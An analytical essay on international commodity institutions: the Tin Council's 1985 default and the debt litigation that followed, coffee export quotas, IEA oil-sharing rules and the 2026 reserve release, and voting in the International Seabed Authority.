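As the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the sterling price of tin fell, and so did the value of the banks' security. Banks asked for more tin as collateral, and brokers asked for larger deposits on the Council's forward contracts, but the Council had already spent its cash.

The Executive Chairman warned members in May that the Council might become insolvent and that they would have to pay any debts its tin did not cover. In September the manager asked them for more money. Producing countries began planning a contribution of £60 million, but none of it arrived in time. In mid-October the banks froze the Council's credit, and on the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that he was suspending operations for lack of funds. The Exchange stopped trading in tin.

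The auditors put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million, with a third owed to sixteen financial institutions and the rest to brokers. Other estimates are lower, probably because the auditors' figure included forward purchases of 63,504 tonnes of tin, which still had some value. Rogers, for example, puts the debts at over £300 million.

Tin had traded at £8,330 a tonne the day before the halt. Within weeks it was at £6,000 on other markets, a fall of 28 per cent, and in March 1986 it dropped below £4,000. A lender who had advanced 75 per cent of the tin's value at the October price therefore held security worth less than the loan by the time the price reached £6,000.

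The creditors proposed a new company to take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the stock gradually over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Most members gave conditional support, but on 6 March 1986 Indonesia and Thailand refused, and the plan collapsed. Indonesia had little reason to pay its £15 million share, since the plan would mainly have helped the creditors and would not have revived support for the tin price.

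Besides the creditors, many people who had never dealt with the Council lost money or work. One broker went bankrupt and six others withdrew from the Exchange's trading floor. Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, while Thailand closed 40 per cent and lost 8,500 jobs. Bolivia laid off more than 20,000 miners. The Council didn't cause all of this, because the surplus would have lowered the price anyway. In Mallory's view, its purchases may have delayed the crash for a few years, and one estimate put the resulting transfer to producers at £500 million in 1984 alone. But fear that creditors would dump the Council's stock made the fall in price worse.

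### Whose debts were they?

The creditors first had to overcome the Council's immunity. A British order of 1972 protected it from lawsuits in the United Kingdom unless it had waived that protection or the creditor was enforcing an arbitration award. Standard Chartered Bank had a waiver in its loan agreement and some brokers had arbitration clauses, so a few creditors recovered tin or cash early. Others found nothing left to claim. The order did not apply outside the United Kingdom, and courts in Malaysia and New York let creditors proceed.

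The creditors stood to recover more from the member governments than from the Council itself. In the main appeal, they gave the English Court of Appeal three arguments for making the governments pay.

The Council's creditors argued that it was only a name for its members acting together. The court disagreed, because the treaty, the Council's agreement with its host government and the British order all treated it as a separate legal person. The Council could also sign contracts and lose arbitrations, which would make little sense if it did not exist apart from its members.

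They also argued that the members shared its debts, as partners in a firm may. Two of the three judges found nothing in the treaty to suggest that the governments had intended this. Lord Justice Nourse dissented because he thought that, where the treaty was silent, international law did not let members escape liability just by creating a separate organisation.

Their last argument was that the Council had bought tin as its members' agent. The majority found no sign of this either, and compared the governments to shareholders in a company.

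The creditors also asked the courts to appoint a receiver, who could enforce on their behalf any right the Council had to demand money from its members. The courts refused, because they would have had to interpret rights under a treaty that Parliament had never made part of English law. They also could not wind up the Council as if it were an English company. The House of Lords dismissed the creditors' final appeal in October 1989.

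The rulings follow from the Council's title. Because the Council was a separate legal person, it could own 52,540 tonnes of tin in its own name, and it alone owed money on them. Under the Third Agreement, no country was liable for such debts without its consent. The Sixth provided for repaying loans by selling tin when the agreement ended, but it didn't specify who would pay if the tin was worth less than the loans.

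The judges still criticised the members' conduct as "unbecoming to an international organization" and thought the governments had at least a moral duty to see the creditors paid in full. In December 1989 the governments settled for £182.5 million without admitting liability. This covered about 40 per cent of the suing creditors' claims. Britain and Japan made up the final shortfall by offering to pay more than their shares.

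### Price, supervision or abuse

The price target explains why the Council needed so much money. Rogers points out that if the Council was slow to lower its range while prices were falling, it ended up with a large stock of tin that was losing value, whereas if it was slow to raise the range while prices were rising, it sold tin at a profit. By 1984 the Council had neither realistic prices nor control over a high share of production, and Prest (1986) concludes in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that such agreements need both.

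Members disagreed about what counted as realistic. The early agreements aimed mainly at stability, but from 1965 they also aimed to increase developing countries' export earnings. Malaysia could therefore defend the floor price as faithful to the treaty, and Canada could defend lowering it on the same grounds.

Weak supervision let the losses grow. Members received edited reports on the stock months late, and the reports omitted the special borrows. The treaty let the Council as a whole, but not individual members, demand information from its chairman at any time. When Britain and the European Community tried to improve the reports in 1983, the members could not agree. This was paralysis in the strict sense, and it probably mattered more than the deadlock of 1985, when most of the tin was already in the stock.

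The members had less excuse for ignorance in the last few months. The chairman had told them plainly what could happen, and the Bank of England had been uneasy since early 1984. The creditors had also been warned. In February 1984, a Bank official told representatives of the Exchange not to assume that governments would provide more money. Some brokers stopped dealing with the Council, but most kept its profitable business. The banks had required tin worth 125 per cent of their loans as security, which suggests that they did not really think they were lending to governments.

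The manager also committed some abuses. He held a quarter more tin than the rules allowed, in other people's names, which exceeded the power that members had granted. In 1985 he squeezed traders who had sold him tin they did not yet own. He was almost the only source of metal for delivery, and McFadden reports that the extra charge for tin available one day sooner reached £800 a ton before the Exchange capped it at £90. But his basic duty was to buy at the floor price while he had funds, and the members had left both the duty and the floor in place.

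The price target was therefore the main cause of the default, and poor supervision made the default much larger. The abuse mattered less because an honest count of the tin would have stopped the buying sooner but would not have made the price floor affordable.

### The rubber stock

The International Natural Rubber Organization also owned a buffer stock, but it relied on its members' contributions. In 1985 it nearly ran out of money defending its floor price. McFadden describes how bankers, alarmed by the Tin Council's debts, would not accept the rubber organisation's stock as security for loans to buy more. Then a bad harvest raised the price. After the tin default, the rubber agreement's members added a clause limiting their liability to what they had contributed. The organisation was wound up in 1999.

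This comparison can't fully isolate the effect of borrowing, because the rubber organisation was also lucky with the harvest, and its agreement required detailed monthly reports on every transaction and specified which futures contracts its manager could use. The Tin Council's own experience in 1958 is a useful check. The Council had the same kind of stock then and ran out of money in the same way, but it had no debts.

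In both cases title exposed the members to a fall in the price, but only up to what they had paid in. Borrowing let the Tin Council pass further losses to outsiders. It also let the manager keep buying without asking governments for more money, so the banks, rather than governments, stopped him in October 1985.

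## Coffee quotas and oil sharing, 1962 to 2026: allocation without ownership

Between 1962 and 1989, the International Coffee Organization tried to support the price of coffee by dividing the right to export among producing countries. Those countries kept title to their coffee and custody of it, so the organization had no stock on which it could lose money. The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded by industrial countries in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, received a similar power over oil. Its members keep the emergency stocks, but the founding treaty obliges them to share supplies in a severe shortage.

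### How a coffee quota worked

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (1986) contains the rules for the last years of the quotas. Each year a Council of all members set a global export quota, based mainly on importing members' likely consumption. From October 1984, at least 70 per cent of the quota followed fixed national shares, and the rest the size of each exporter's verified stocks.

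If the Council had 50 million bags to divide, a country with 20 per cent of the fixed shares and 10 per cent of the stocks could export 7 million bags from the fixed part and 1.5 million from the variable part. Doubling its share of the stocks would add another 1.5 million. The organisation therefore rewarded governments for storing coffee, although it stored none itself. The agreement ordered only a study of an international stock.

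Every shipment needed a certificate of origin, and the organisation could require exporters to validate it with stamps the organisation issued. While quotas were in force, customs officers in importing member countries had to turn away coffee that arrived without a valid certificate, so the organisation could keep unauthorised coffee out of the best markets without storing any itself. A country that exceeded its quarterly quota by 100,000 bags lost 110,000 bags from later quotas, and after a third offence, it also lost its votes. The Executive Director, who headed the staff, could withhold stamps from a country that failed to pay certain levies or supply statistics.

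### How close Brazil and the United States came to a veto

Exporters and importers each had 1,000 votes as a group, and every decision on quotas needed two thirds of the votes cast in each group. If everyone voted, a motion needed 667 votes in each group, so 334 votes in either could block it. No member could have more than 400 votes, a cap that still left room for one large member to veto a decision. The obvious candidates were Brazil, the largest exporter, and the United States, the largest importer.

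Most votes depended on each member's trade over the previous four years. Under this formula, Brazil needed about 39 per cent of exports to reach 334 votes. With roughly 30 per cent, about its share in the 1980s, it would have had at most 260 votes and needed at least 74 more from its allies. The United States needed about 38 per cent of imports to reach the same total, assuming 25 importing members. In the early 1960s it bought around half the world's coffee, enough to reach the cap under these rules. By the 1980s its share was probably nearer 30 per cent, which would have given it about 270 votes.

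Even a member with 400 votes could not have blocked a quota decision alone. If three or fewer members on one side defeated a motion, a simple majority could call a second vote. If two or fewer defeated it again, a simple majority could call a third. The motion passed if only one exporter or importer then kept it from reaching two thirds. To block a decision, Brazil or the United States therefore needed at least one partner, however small, as well as a third of the votes.

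The override did not apply to renewing the agreement, which required 58 per cent of the members and 70 per cent of the votes on each side. One member with 301 votes could block renewal, and Brazil was only about 40 votes short of that.

The default rule favoured members who wanted the quotas to end. If the Council failed to agree on the coming year's quotas while prices were low, the Executive Director set a global quota and divided it according to the formula. But if the Council still had not agreed on prices and quotas after the first quarter, his quotas lapsed and everyone could export freely. In the Tin Council, by contrast, deadlock had kept the manager buying.

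### Who gained from the quotas

Suppose that without quotas all coffee would sell for $120 a bag. With quotas it sells for $150 in member countries and $90 elsewhere, because exporters send their surplus there. An established exporter whose quota covers 95 per cent of its crop averages $147 a bag. A country that has recently expanded production and has a quota for only half its crop averages $120, so it gains nothing.

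Consumers in member countries pay $30 more for each bag in this example, and those elsewhere pay $30 less. The $60 gap between the two prices is the quota rent, the extra income from permission to sell in the higher-priced market. The agreement gave quotas to countries, so each government decided who received the permits and could pass the rent on to growers, tax it, or leave it with exporting firms.

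The agreement did not limit sales to non-members, but governments promised not to let non-members buy on better terms than importing members. In practice, exporters sold their surplus coffee to non-members at a discount. A trader who bought this coffee and brought it into a member country on false papers could make up to $60 a bag in the example. Importing members also had to limit what they bought from non-members, which closed the legal route for this coffee without making smuggling less profitable.

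Evidence that quotas steadied the coffee price is thin. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* finds that price volatility fell under the post-war tin and wheat agreements, rose under the sugar agreement, and stayed similar under the others, including coffee. This comparison can't isolate the effect of quotas. Frost and drought in Brazil moved the coffee price whatever the Council did, and the agreement's lifetime includes years without quotas, because they normally lapsed when the price stayed well above the agreed range. Quotas could also have raised the average price without changing its volatility, and the average probably mattered more to exporters.

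### The breakdown of 1989

Changing countries' shares was harder than setting the total. When the Council changed the global quota during a year, it normally changed every large exporter's quota by the same percentage. But giving one country a larger share meant giving others a smaller one, and the countries that stood to lose needed only a third of the exporters' votes to prevent it.

The agreement was due to expire on 30 September 1989. In the talks on a successor, the United States and several producers of mild arabica coffee wanted an end to discounted sales outside the agreement and larger quotas for mild arabica, which consumers increasingly preferred. Brazil refused to accept a smaller share. The Council suspended the quotas in July 1989, and prices fell steeply.

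The World Bank blames the collapse on Viet Nam's emergence as a major exporter, but most of Viet Nam's growth came in the 1990s, after the quotas had ended. The Bank is right, though, that new producers can undermine quotas. Brazil's controls after 1905 and the wartime Inter-American Coffee Agreement each raised prices and encouraged planting elsewhere. Quotas based on past exports give a growing producer a reason to leave or stay out, and each one that does weakens the quotas for the rest.

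The organisation survived as a forum and a source of statistics. The preamble to the *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024) is about sustainable development and cooperation with the private sector.

### Sharing oil by formula

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (text as amended in February 2022, from the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv) requires each member to keep emergency oil reserves equal to a set number of days of its net oil imports. The requirement began at 60 days, and the treaty provided for an increase to 90. Members can also count spare production capacity, the ability to switch to other fuels, and oil held in another country whose government has promised not to obstruct its transfer.

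Sharing begins when the members as a group lose, or can expect to lose, supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if the loss reaches 12 per cent. Members cover the rest of the shortage from their reserves, in proportion to each member's reserve obligation. A member's *supply right* is its reduced consumption minus the amount it should take from its reserves. If its production and imports exceed its supply right, it must give up the excess, and if they fall short, it receives the difference.

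Suppose the group has three member countries, which together consume 2 million barrels a day. The large producer normally imports 400,000, the importer 600,000 and the small producer 200,000, so their reserve obligations are in the ratio 2:3:1. An embargo aimed mainly at the importer then removes 200,000 barrels a day, or 10 per cent of the group's consumption. The table gives thousands of barrels a day.

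| | Large producer | Importer | Small producer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Consumption after a 7 per cent cut | 930 | 558 | 372 | 1,860 |
| To come from reserves | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Supply right | 910 | 528 | 362 | 1,800 |
| Production and imports in the crisis | 980 | 450 | 370 | 1,800 |
| Gives up or receives | Gives up 70 | Receives 78 | Gives up 8 | 0 |

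The small producer has lost 30,000 barrels a day but still has to give up 8,000, because the importer is much worse off. The importer gets no extra oil if its tanks are empty, because the formula uses the reserves it was supposed to keep. It has to pay roughly the market price for the oil it receives, so sharing protects it from running short but not from high prices.

The default rule makes sharing difficult to avoid. When the IEA's staff, the Secretariat, find that supplies have fallen far enough, member governments have up to eight days to review the finding. The measures then take effect within 15 days unless the Governing Board, which includes every member, votes to stop or change them. Under the 2022 weights, stopping them takes the support of 23 of the 30 members listed and 114 of the 190 combined votes, which partly reflect oil consumption. The United States, with 45 combined votes,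 can't stop sharing alone or keep it going if every other member wants to stop.

A similar rule protects a single member that loses more than 7 per cent of its consumption. It bears the first 7 per cent itself, and the others supply the rest. Stopping this requires the votes of 27 of the 30 members, so even an unpopular country can keep the help with the support of three others.

The weak point is the Secretariat's finding. If the staff don't make one, any member can take the matter to the Board, but a majority must then agree that the conditions exist, so members with 77 of the 190 votes can prevent sharing by withholding their support. The officials who judge what the group "can reasonably be expected" to lose also have a good deal of discretion, and they answer to the same governments.

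### Why governments released stocks instead

The 7 per cent threshold limited sharing to a rare kind of crisis. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, oil prices more than doubled, although the members' combined loss of supply stayed below the threshold. By contrast, governments can release stocks whenever they agree to.

Sharing also adds no oil beyond what comes out of the reserves. In the example, the reserves supply 60,000 barrels a day and lower consumption covers the other 140,000. The transfers determine which country bears the shortage. In an open market, a buyer that has lost its supplier can outbid others for a cargo, so prices allocate much of the shortage without a formula, though they favour whoever can pay. A stock release still uses the reserves but leaves the transfers to traders.

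A stock release is also politically easier than oil sharing, under which the large producer would have to tell its companies to send 70,000 barrels a day abroad while its own drivers faced a compulsory cut. In a stock release, each government decides which tanks to open and when, and can present the decision as help for its own consumers.

The treaty requires a unanimous vote for the Board to adopt emergency measures outside the sharing rules, so any member can veto them. This is formally a much harder test than the one for sharing, but a reluctant government has little reason to use its veto when the others will let it release oil at its own pace.

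The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis* lists six coordinated releases, two in 2022 and one each in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2026. Their effect on prices is hard to establish. *International Energy Agency calls for release of strategic oil reserves* (González, 2026) reports that prices fell by more than 20 per cent on the first day of the American-led attack on Iraq in 1991, when members were also releasing oil. In 2022 prices rose by 20 per cent, and investors took the release as a sign that the crisis was worse than they had thought. Both times, the release coincided with war news that could have moved prices by itself.

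### The release of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, equal to about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. The previous record was 182.7 million barrels, in 2022 (The Indian Express, *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil*, 2026).

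Formal sharing may well have been available. ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026) quotes an analyst who put the members' consumption at roughly 45 million barrels a day, so a loss of about 3.2 million barrels a day would have reached the threshold. Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* reports that world supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The members would have reached the threshold by bearing two fifths of that loss, slightly less than their share of world consumption. How much they lost is uncertain because several of them produce a lot of oil.

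Japan had an even stronger case for help as a single member, since about 70 per cent of its oil imports pass through the strait. But the governments, including Japan's, agreed on a release. The sharing system therefore looks dormant rather than paralysed, because no government blocked its use.

Some press reports overstated the IEA's power. The Whistler wrote that the agency "holds" more than 1.2 billion barrels, but these are its members' public stocks, and companies hold another 600 million under government orders. Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets* describes an order in its headline but quotes the German minister promising to comply with a "request". Germany offered 19.5 million barrels, Britain 13.5 million and Japan about 80 million.

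Each government set its own timetable. By 7 October members had released about 325 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). This averaged roughly 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, or about a fifth of the fall in world supply. World consumption was meanwhile 4.4 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, so using less oil closed nearly three times as much of the gap as the emergency stocks did. High prices caused much of that reduction and determined which consumers went without.

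The release then accelerated for reasons largely unrelated to the original emergency. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* ("Who will refill the oil reserves?") reports that the Trump administration, wanting lower fuel prices before the 3 November elections, pressed the Group of Seven large economies into agreeing to release up to 100 million barrels. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan thought most of this oil was already part of the March pledge. The European Commission insisted on staying within the 400 million barrels.

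On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries "in line with national circumstances". Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that some members had already released more than they had promised and others intended to. By early November releases totalled 349 million barrels. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* reports plans to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, which would bring the total to about 420 million.

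By then the IEA was forecasting that supply would exceed demand by about 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of the year, so the election may explain the timing better than any shortage of crude. The diesel deliveries fit the reserves' purpose much better, because diesel was still close to record prices in many markets. The release included about 15 million barrels of it, almost all from French and German public stocks.

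### Allocation without the keys

The coffee quotas show that a body can allocate a resource it neither owns nor holds, provided someone other than the quota holder controls a point the goods must pass through. Brazil held its coffee in its own ports, but American and European customs officers could refuse it. The quotas worked only as long as importing governments were willing to enforce them despite the higher prices for their own consumers, and any of these governments could leave on 90 days' notice.

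Oil sharing has no equivalent checkpoint. A country obliged to give up oil has the wells, tanks and export terminals, and the treaty relies on that country's own laws to make its companies deliver. The obligation becomes legally binding unless the Board stops the measures, but nobody at the border can enforce it. A government would have to comply while its own voters were short of fuel, and no stock release has ever required a government to do that.

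Some members have accepted a smaller version of the same risk. Industry holds all of Britain's emergency oil under arrangements with the government, and about 15 per cent of it is in other European countries, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany. In a severe shortage, Britain would depend on those countries' governments to let the oil leave, much as a buyer from the fuel bank at Ulba would depend on Kazakhstan.

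Members also decide how far to run their reserves down. The American reserve, the world's largest, had fallen to 282.7 million barrels by mid-October, its lowest level since 1982. The treaty sets the reserve obligation in days of net imports, and the United States has recently exported more oil than it imports, so the other members cannot use the treaty to make the United States refill its reserve.

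## The seabed since 1970: minerals held for mankind and allocated by vote

Coffee and oil come from the territory of some country, so a body that allocates them depends on that country's government, but the deep ocean floor has no host state. On 17 December 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, to be the common heritage of mankind. Governments turned the declaration into detailed rules in a treaty they signed at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982. The Centre for International Law's *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) reproduces the treaty.

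The convention calls this seabed "the Area" and puts its minerals under the International Seabed Authority, which began work in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1994. The Authority has 172 members, including the European Union. The United States never ratified the convention and attends only as an observer.

Miners are most interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 and that nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale.

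### Who owns a nodule

A nodule on the floor of the Area belongs to no state or company. Article 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, vests all rights in the resources "in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Nobody, including the Authority, can sell the deposits. When a licensed miner lifts a nodule, title passes to the miner, who can then sell the nodule under the Authority's rules.

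The Authority only acts on the owner's behalf, and that role ends when the nodule leaves the seabed. Euratom's arrangement is almost the reverse, since the Community keeps title to the fuel while a company uses it up.

The Authority also never has custody. The nodules lie several kilometres down, where nobody guards them. Once a miner lifts them, they are on a ship under the law of the state where it is registered, and later in a port under the law of the port's state. If a ship collected nodules without a licence, the Authority would have to ask one of those states to act.

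This makes the Authority more like a trustee that can issue licences than like an owner. It must act for others, share the financial benefits fairly and protect the marine environment. But a trustee usually holds legal title and can often sell the property, whereas the Authority can only decide who may mine the seabed. Mankind also can't sue the Authority the way a trust's beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee, although member states and mining contractors can bring cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. Two mining contractors were the first to sue the Authority there, in 2026.

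As a trustee with no stock of metal, the Authority avoids some of the Tin Council's dangers. If the nickel price halves, the miners bear the loss and the Authority has no metal for a bank to seize. It would miss out on income, but its members have yet to settle how to share any. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing among the questions still open after the Authority's Council met in March.

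### The powers industrial states rejected

The 1982 text gave the Authority the power to license. The Authority would also have influenced how much metal reached the market and run its own mining company, the Enterprise.

The Enterprise would get its sites from *reserved areas*. A company applying for a contract had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company got the other. If a company surveyed 150,000 square kilometres and divided it so that one half held all the best nodules, it risked losing that half. The rule gave the company a reason to divide the area honestly and the Authority a surveyed site without the cost of exploring it.

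The convention set a production ceiling for roughly the first twenty years of seabed mining and tied it to the trend in world nickel consumption. Seabed mines could supply all the growth from the five years before mining began, and 60 per cent of the growth after that. If consumption rose from 800,000 to 900,000 tonnes over those five years and then reached 1 million, the ceiling would be 100,000 tonnes plus 60 per cent of the next 100,000, or 160,000 tonnes. The convention set aside 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, which would leave 122,000 for everyone else. If miners wanted to produce more than that, the Authority would choose among them.

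Contractors also had to make their mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment on the open market. Developing countries that planned to mine a reserved area could claim the same right. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. This guarantee, which the Tin Council's creditors had lacked, would have exposed taxpayers in the richest member states to the losses of a company they did not control.

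A private miner would thus have needed a licence from a body whose own company could compete with it, using the miner's technology on a site the miner had surveyed. Developing countries reasonably replied that only a few countries had companies able to mine the deep sea, and that without some such arrangement those companies would take most of the benefit from a resource that supposedly belonged to everyone. Exporters of copper, nickel and cobalt also feared that large amounts of seabed metal would ruin their mines.

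The production ceiling is the hardest of these powers to defend as a service to mankind, because it would have protected land-based producers, including a rich country like Canada, at the expense of everyone who bought nickel. The technology-transfer rule was milder than its reputation suggests, since the Enterprise would have had to pay for the technology.

Industrial states also objected to the provisions for changing the system. A review conference was to meet fifteen years after commercial mining began, and it could eventually have adopted amendments by a three-quarters majority. Once three quarters of the members had ratified them, these amendments would have bound even the states that voted against them. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it.

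### What the 1994 agreement removed

By 1990 commercial mining seemed a long way off, and many developing countries had moved towards market economics. The convention was also about to take effect without most of the governments whose companies could mine the seabed and whose contributions would fund the Authority. Four years of consultations produced the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

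| | Convention of 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production limits | Ceiling based on growth in nickel consumption | None; miners state their expected maximum output, and world trade rules restrict subsidies |
| Reserved areas | Half of each surveyed area, for the Enterprise or developing countries | Kept, but the company that gave up the area gets first refusal on a joint venture with the Enterprise there |
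| Technology | Contractors must make it available on fair commercial terms | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help |
| The Enterprise | First mine financed by member states | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures, and until then the Authority's staff perform its functions |
| Changing the system | Review conference can bind dissenting states | Ordinary amendment procedures |

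The Authority thus lost its power over the total quantity of metal mined, but it still decides who may mine, where and on what conditions. The agreement also bars it from borrowing to cover its administrative budget, so the member governments that fund that budget keep an informal veto.

Reserved areas survived largely intact, but they have not worked quite as their supporters hoped. Nauru and Tonga sponsored two companies, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), that obtained exploration contracts for reserved areas in 2011 and 2012. Both are subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The two island states can still earn money from sponsorship, and they could hardly have financed a mine themselves. But most of the commercial interest in these areas now lies with foreign investors.

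The 1994 agreement also moved power from the Assembly, where every member has a vote, to the Council, which has 36 members. On any matter the Council also has competence over, the Assembly must base its decision on the Council's recommendation. If the Assembly disagrees, it can only return the matter to the Council.

### Thirty-six seats

The Assembly elects the Council in five groups. Four seats go to major consumers or importers of the minerals, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters from land-based mines. Six go to developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states. The Assembly fills the other eighteen so as to spread the membership across the world's regions.

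For voting, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a *chamber*. The developing countries in the remaining two groups together form a fourth. Developed countries elected to the regional seats belong to no chamber, although their votes count in the total. This system is a distributed majority like those of the tin and coffee bodies, but with four voting groups instead of two.

Members first try to reach consensus. If that fails on an ordinary question of substance, a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, or 24 if all 36 members vote, and no chamber may have a majority against it. Three members are a majority in a four-seat chamber, so three investors can block a decision that the other 33 members support. Two investors are not enough, because an evenly split chamber has no majority against the decision.

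Under the 1982 rules, the hardest questions put to a vote required three quarters of the Council, so a blocking group needed ten members if all 36 voted. The chamber system cut that number to three, a large concession to the industrial states. The agreement also guarantees the United States a consumer seat, if it wants one, as the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect. With that seat, it would need only two allies in the chamber to block a decision.

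Mining applications go first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts elected by the Council. The Commission can decide by a simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the application unless two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each chamber, are for rejection.

Suppose the Commission recommends a mine and 34 of the 36 Council members vote to reject it. The two who vote against rejection belong to the four-member investors' chamber, and their own companies expect to apply soon. Their votes tie the chamber at two each, so it has no majority for rejection and the mine goes ahead. If they abstained, the other two investors would be a majority of those voting and the rejection would stand.

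If the Council does not reach a decision on a recommended mine, the application passes automatically, normally after 60 days, and the applicant gets its contract. By contrast, a new policy is not adopted if members deadlock over it.

| Question before the Council | Smallest group that can prevent it | Result if the Council does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an ordinary decision | 3 members of a four-seat chamber | No new decision |
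| Rejecting a mine the Commission recommends | 2 members of a four-seat chamber | The mine is approved |
| Approving a mine the Commission does not recommend | 3 members of a four-seat chamber | No approval |
| Adopting rules for mining | Any 1 member | No rules |

Coleman's method gives a rough measure of the difference by counting the possible sets of supporters that can carry each decision. If 19 of the members in the last two groups are developing countries, about 2.5 per cent of all possible sets can carry an ordinary decision, close to the figure for the UN Security Council, but only about 0.7 per cent can reject a recommended mine.

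The Commission therefore has more influence than its advisory role suggests. If its experts vote narrowly in favour of an application, opponents need an overwhelming majority in the Council to reject it. If one or two experts change their minds and the Commission makes no recommendation, the applicant needs two thirds of the Council's votes and no opposition from any chamber. A state that cares about a particular mine might do better to influence the Commission than to lobby the Council.

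The bias towards applicants predates 1994. Under the original convention, the Council could reject a recommended application only by consensus among its members, not counting the states sponsoring it, so one friendly government could save the application. The drafters wanted companies to be able to spend large sums on exploration without fearing that a hostile majority would refuse them a mine. This is a sensible protection against the kind of political refusal that worried India and the Soviet Union in the nuclear talks, but it also weakens the Council's power to refuse a mine for good reasons, such as doubts about environmental damage.

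### The unfinished mining code

The Authority's rules are together called the *mining code*. They include regulations for exploration but still none for commercial mining. The agreement preserves the convention's requirement that the Council adopt such rules by consensus, so a two-thirds vote cannot override a single member's objection. The Assembly must then approve the rules that the Council adopts.

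The negotiators of 1994 foresaw that opponents might use this to prevent all mining, so they included a deadline. A state whose national intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, based on the convention and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

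Nauru used this clause in June 2021 on behalf of NORI. The two years ended in July 2023 with no code adopted. The Council set a new target of 2025 and missed that as well.

Governments disagree about whether the clause now requires the Council to approve a plan. Read literally, it does. But an instruction to "consider" a plan would have little point if the Council had no choice. The approval must also follow the convention, which requires effective protection of the marine environment, and the Council could reasonably conclude that a particular plan didn't provide it. The view that the Council may refuse seems more persuasive, but the Council would still have to follow the voting rules. If the Commission recommended the plan and the ordinary procedure applied, two members of a four-seat chamber could still prevent its rejection.

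This puts supporters of a moratorium in an awkward position. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries want to hold mining back until scientists know more about the damage it would do. Any of them with a seat on the Council can block the code. But without a code, a company could still apply under the two-year clause, and the Council might have to approve its mine with no agreed rules on liability or compensation. Supporters of a moratorium are also far short of the two thirds they would need in the Assembly, about 115 votes if every member took part.

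No company has tested this yet, because none has applied to the Authority to mine. A provisional approval may not be worth much to a company that has to raise money for ships and equipment before it knows what it will owe the Authority.

Drafting of the mining code has been slow. The Council finished a second reading of 107 draft regulations in 2025, but IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* describes the text as still heavily bracketed, meaning that delegates had not agreed on many passages. In early 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to complete the code by the end of the year, though she had previously expected it to take several years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes the change partly to American plans to license mining independently, and quotes a campaigner who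 counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements.

The meetings in July 2026 ended without a code. Members agreed on a budget and on provisional observer status for mining companies, but they again postponed a review of how well the Authority does its job. The International Seabed Authority's calendar (2026) lists no further Council meeting that year, so members could not meet Carvalho's target unless they arranged an extra one.

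The deadlock is partly paralysis in the strict sense, because the Council has the power to make rules and Nauru formally asked it to, but it can't act without the consent of governments that prefer delay. The consensus rule is not the only cause, though. So many passages are still open that it is far from clear whether even a two-thirds majority would have supported any one text. Leaving the seabed unmined is also not necessarily a loss, because nobody knows how well these ecosystems would recover from mining, and the nodules will still be there in twenty years.

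### Licences from Washington, contracts from Kingston

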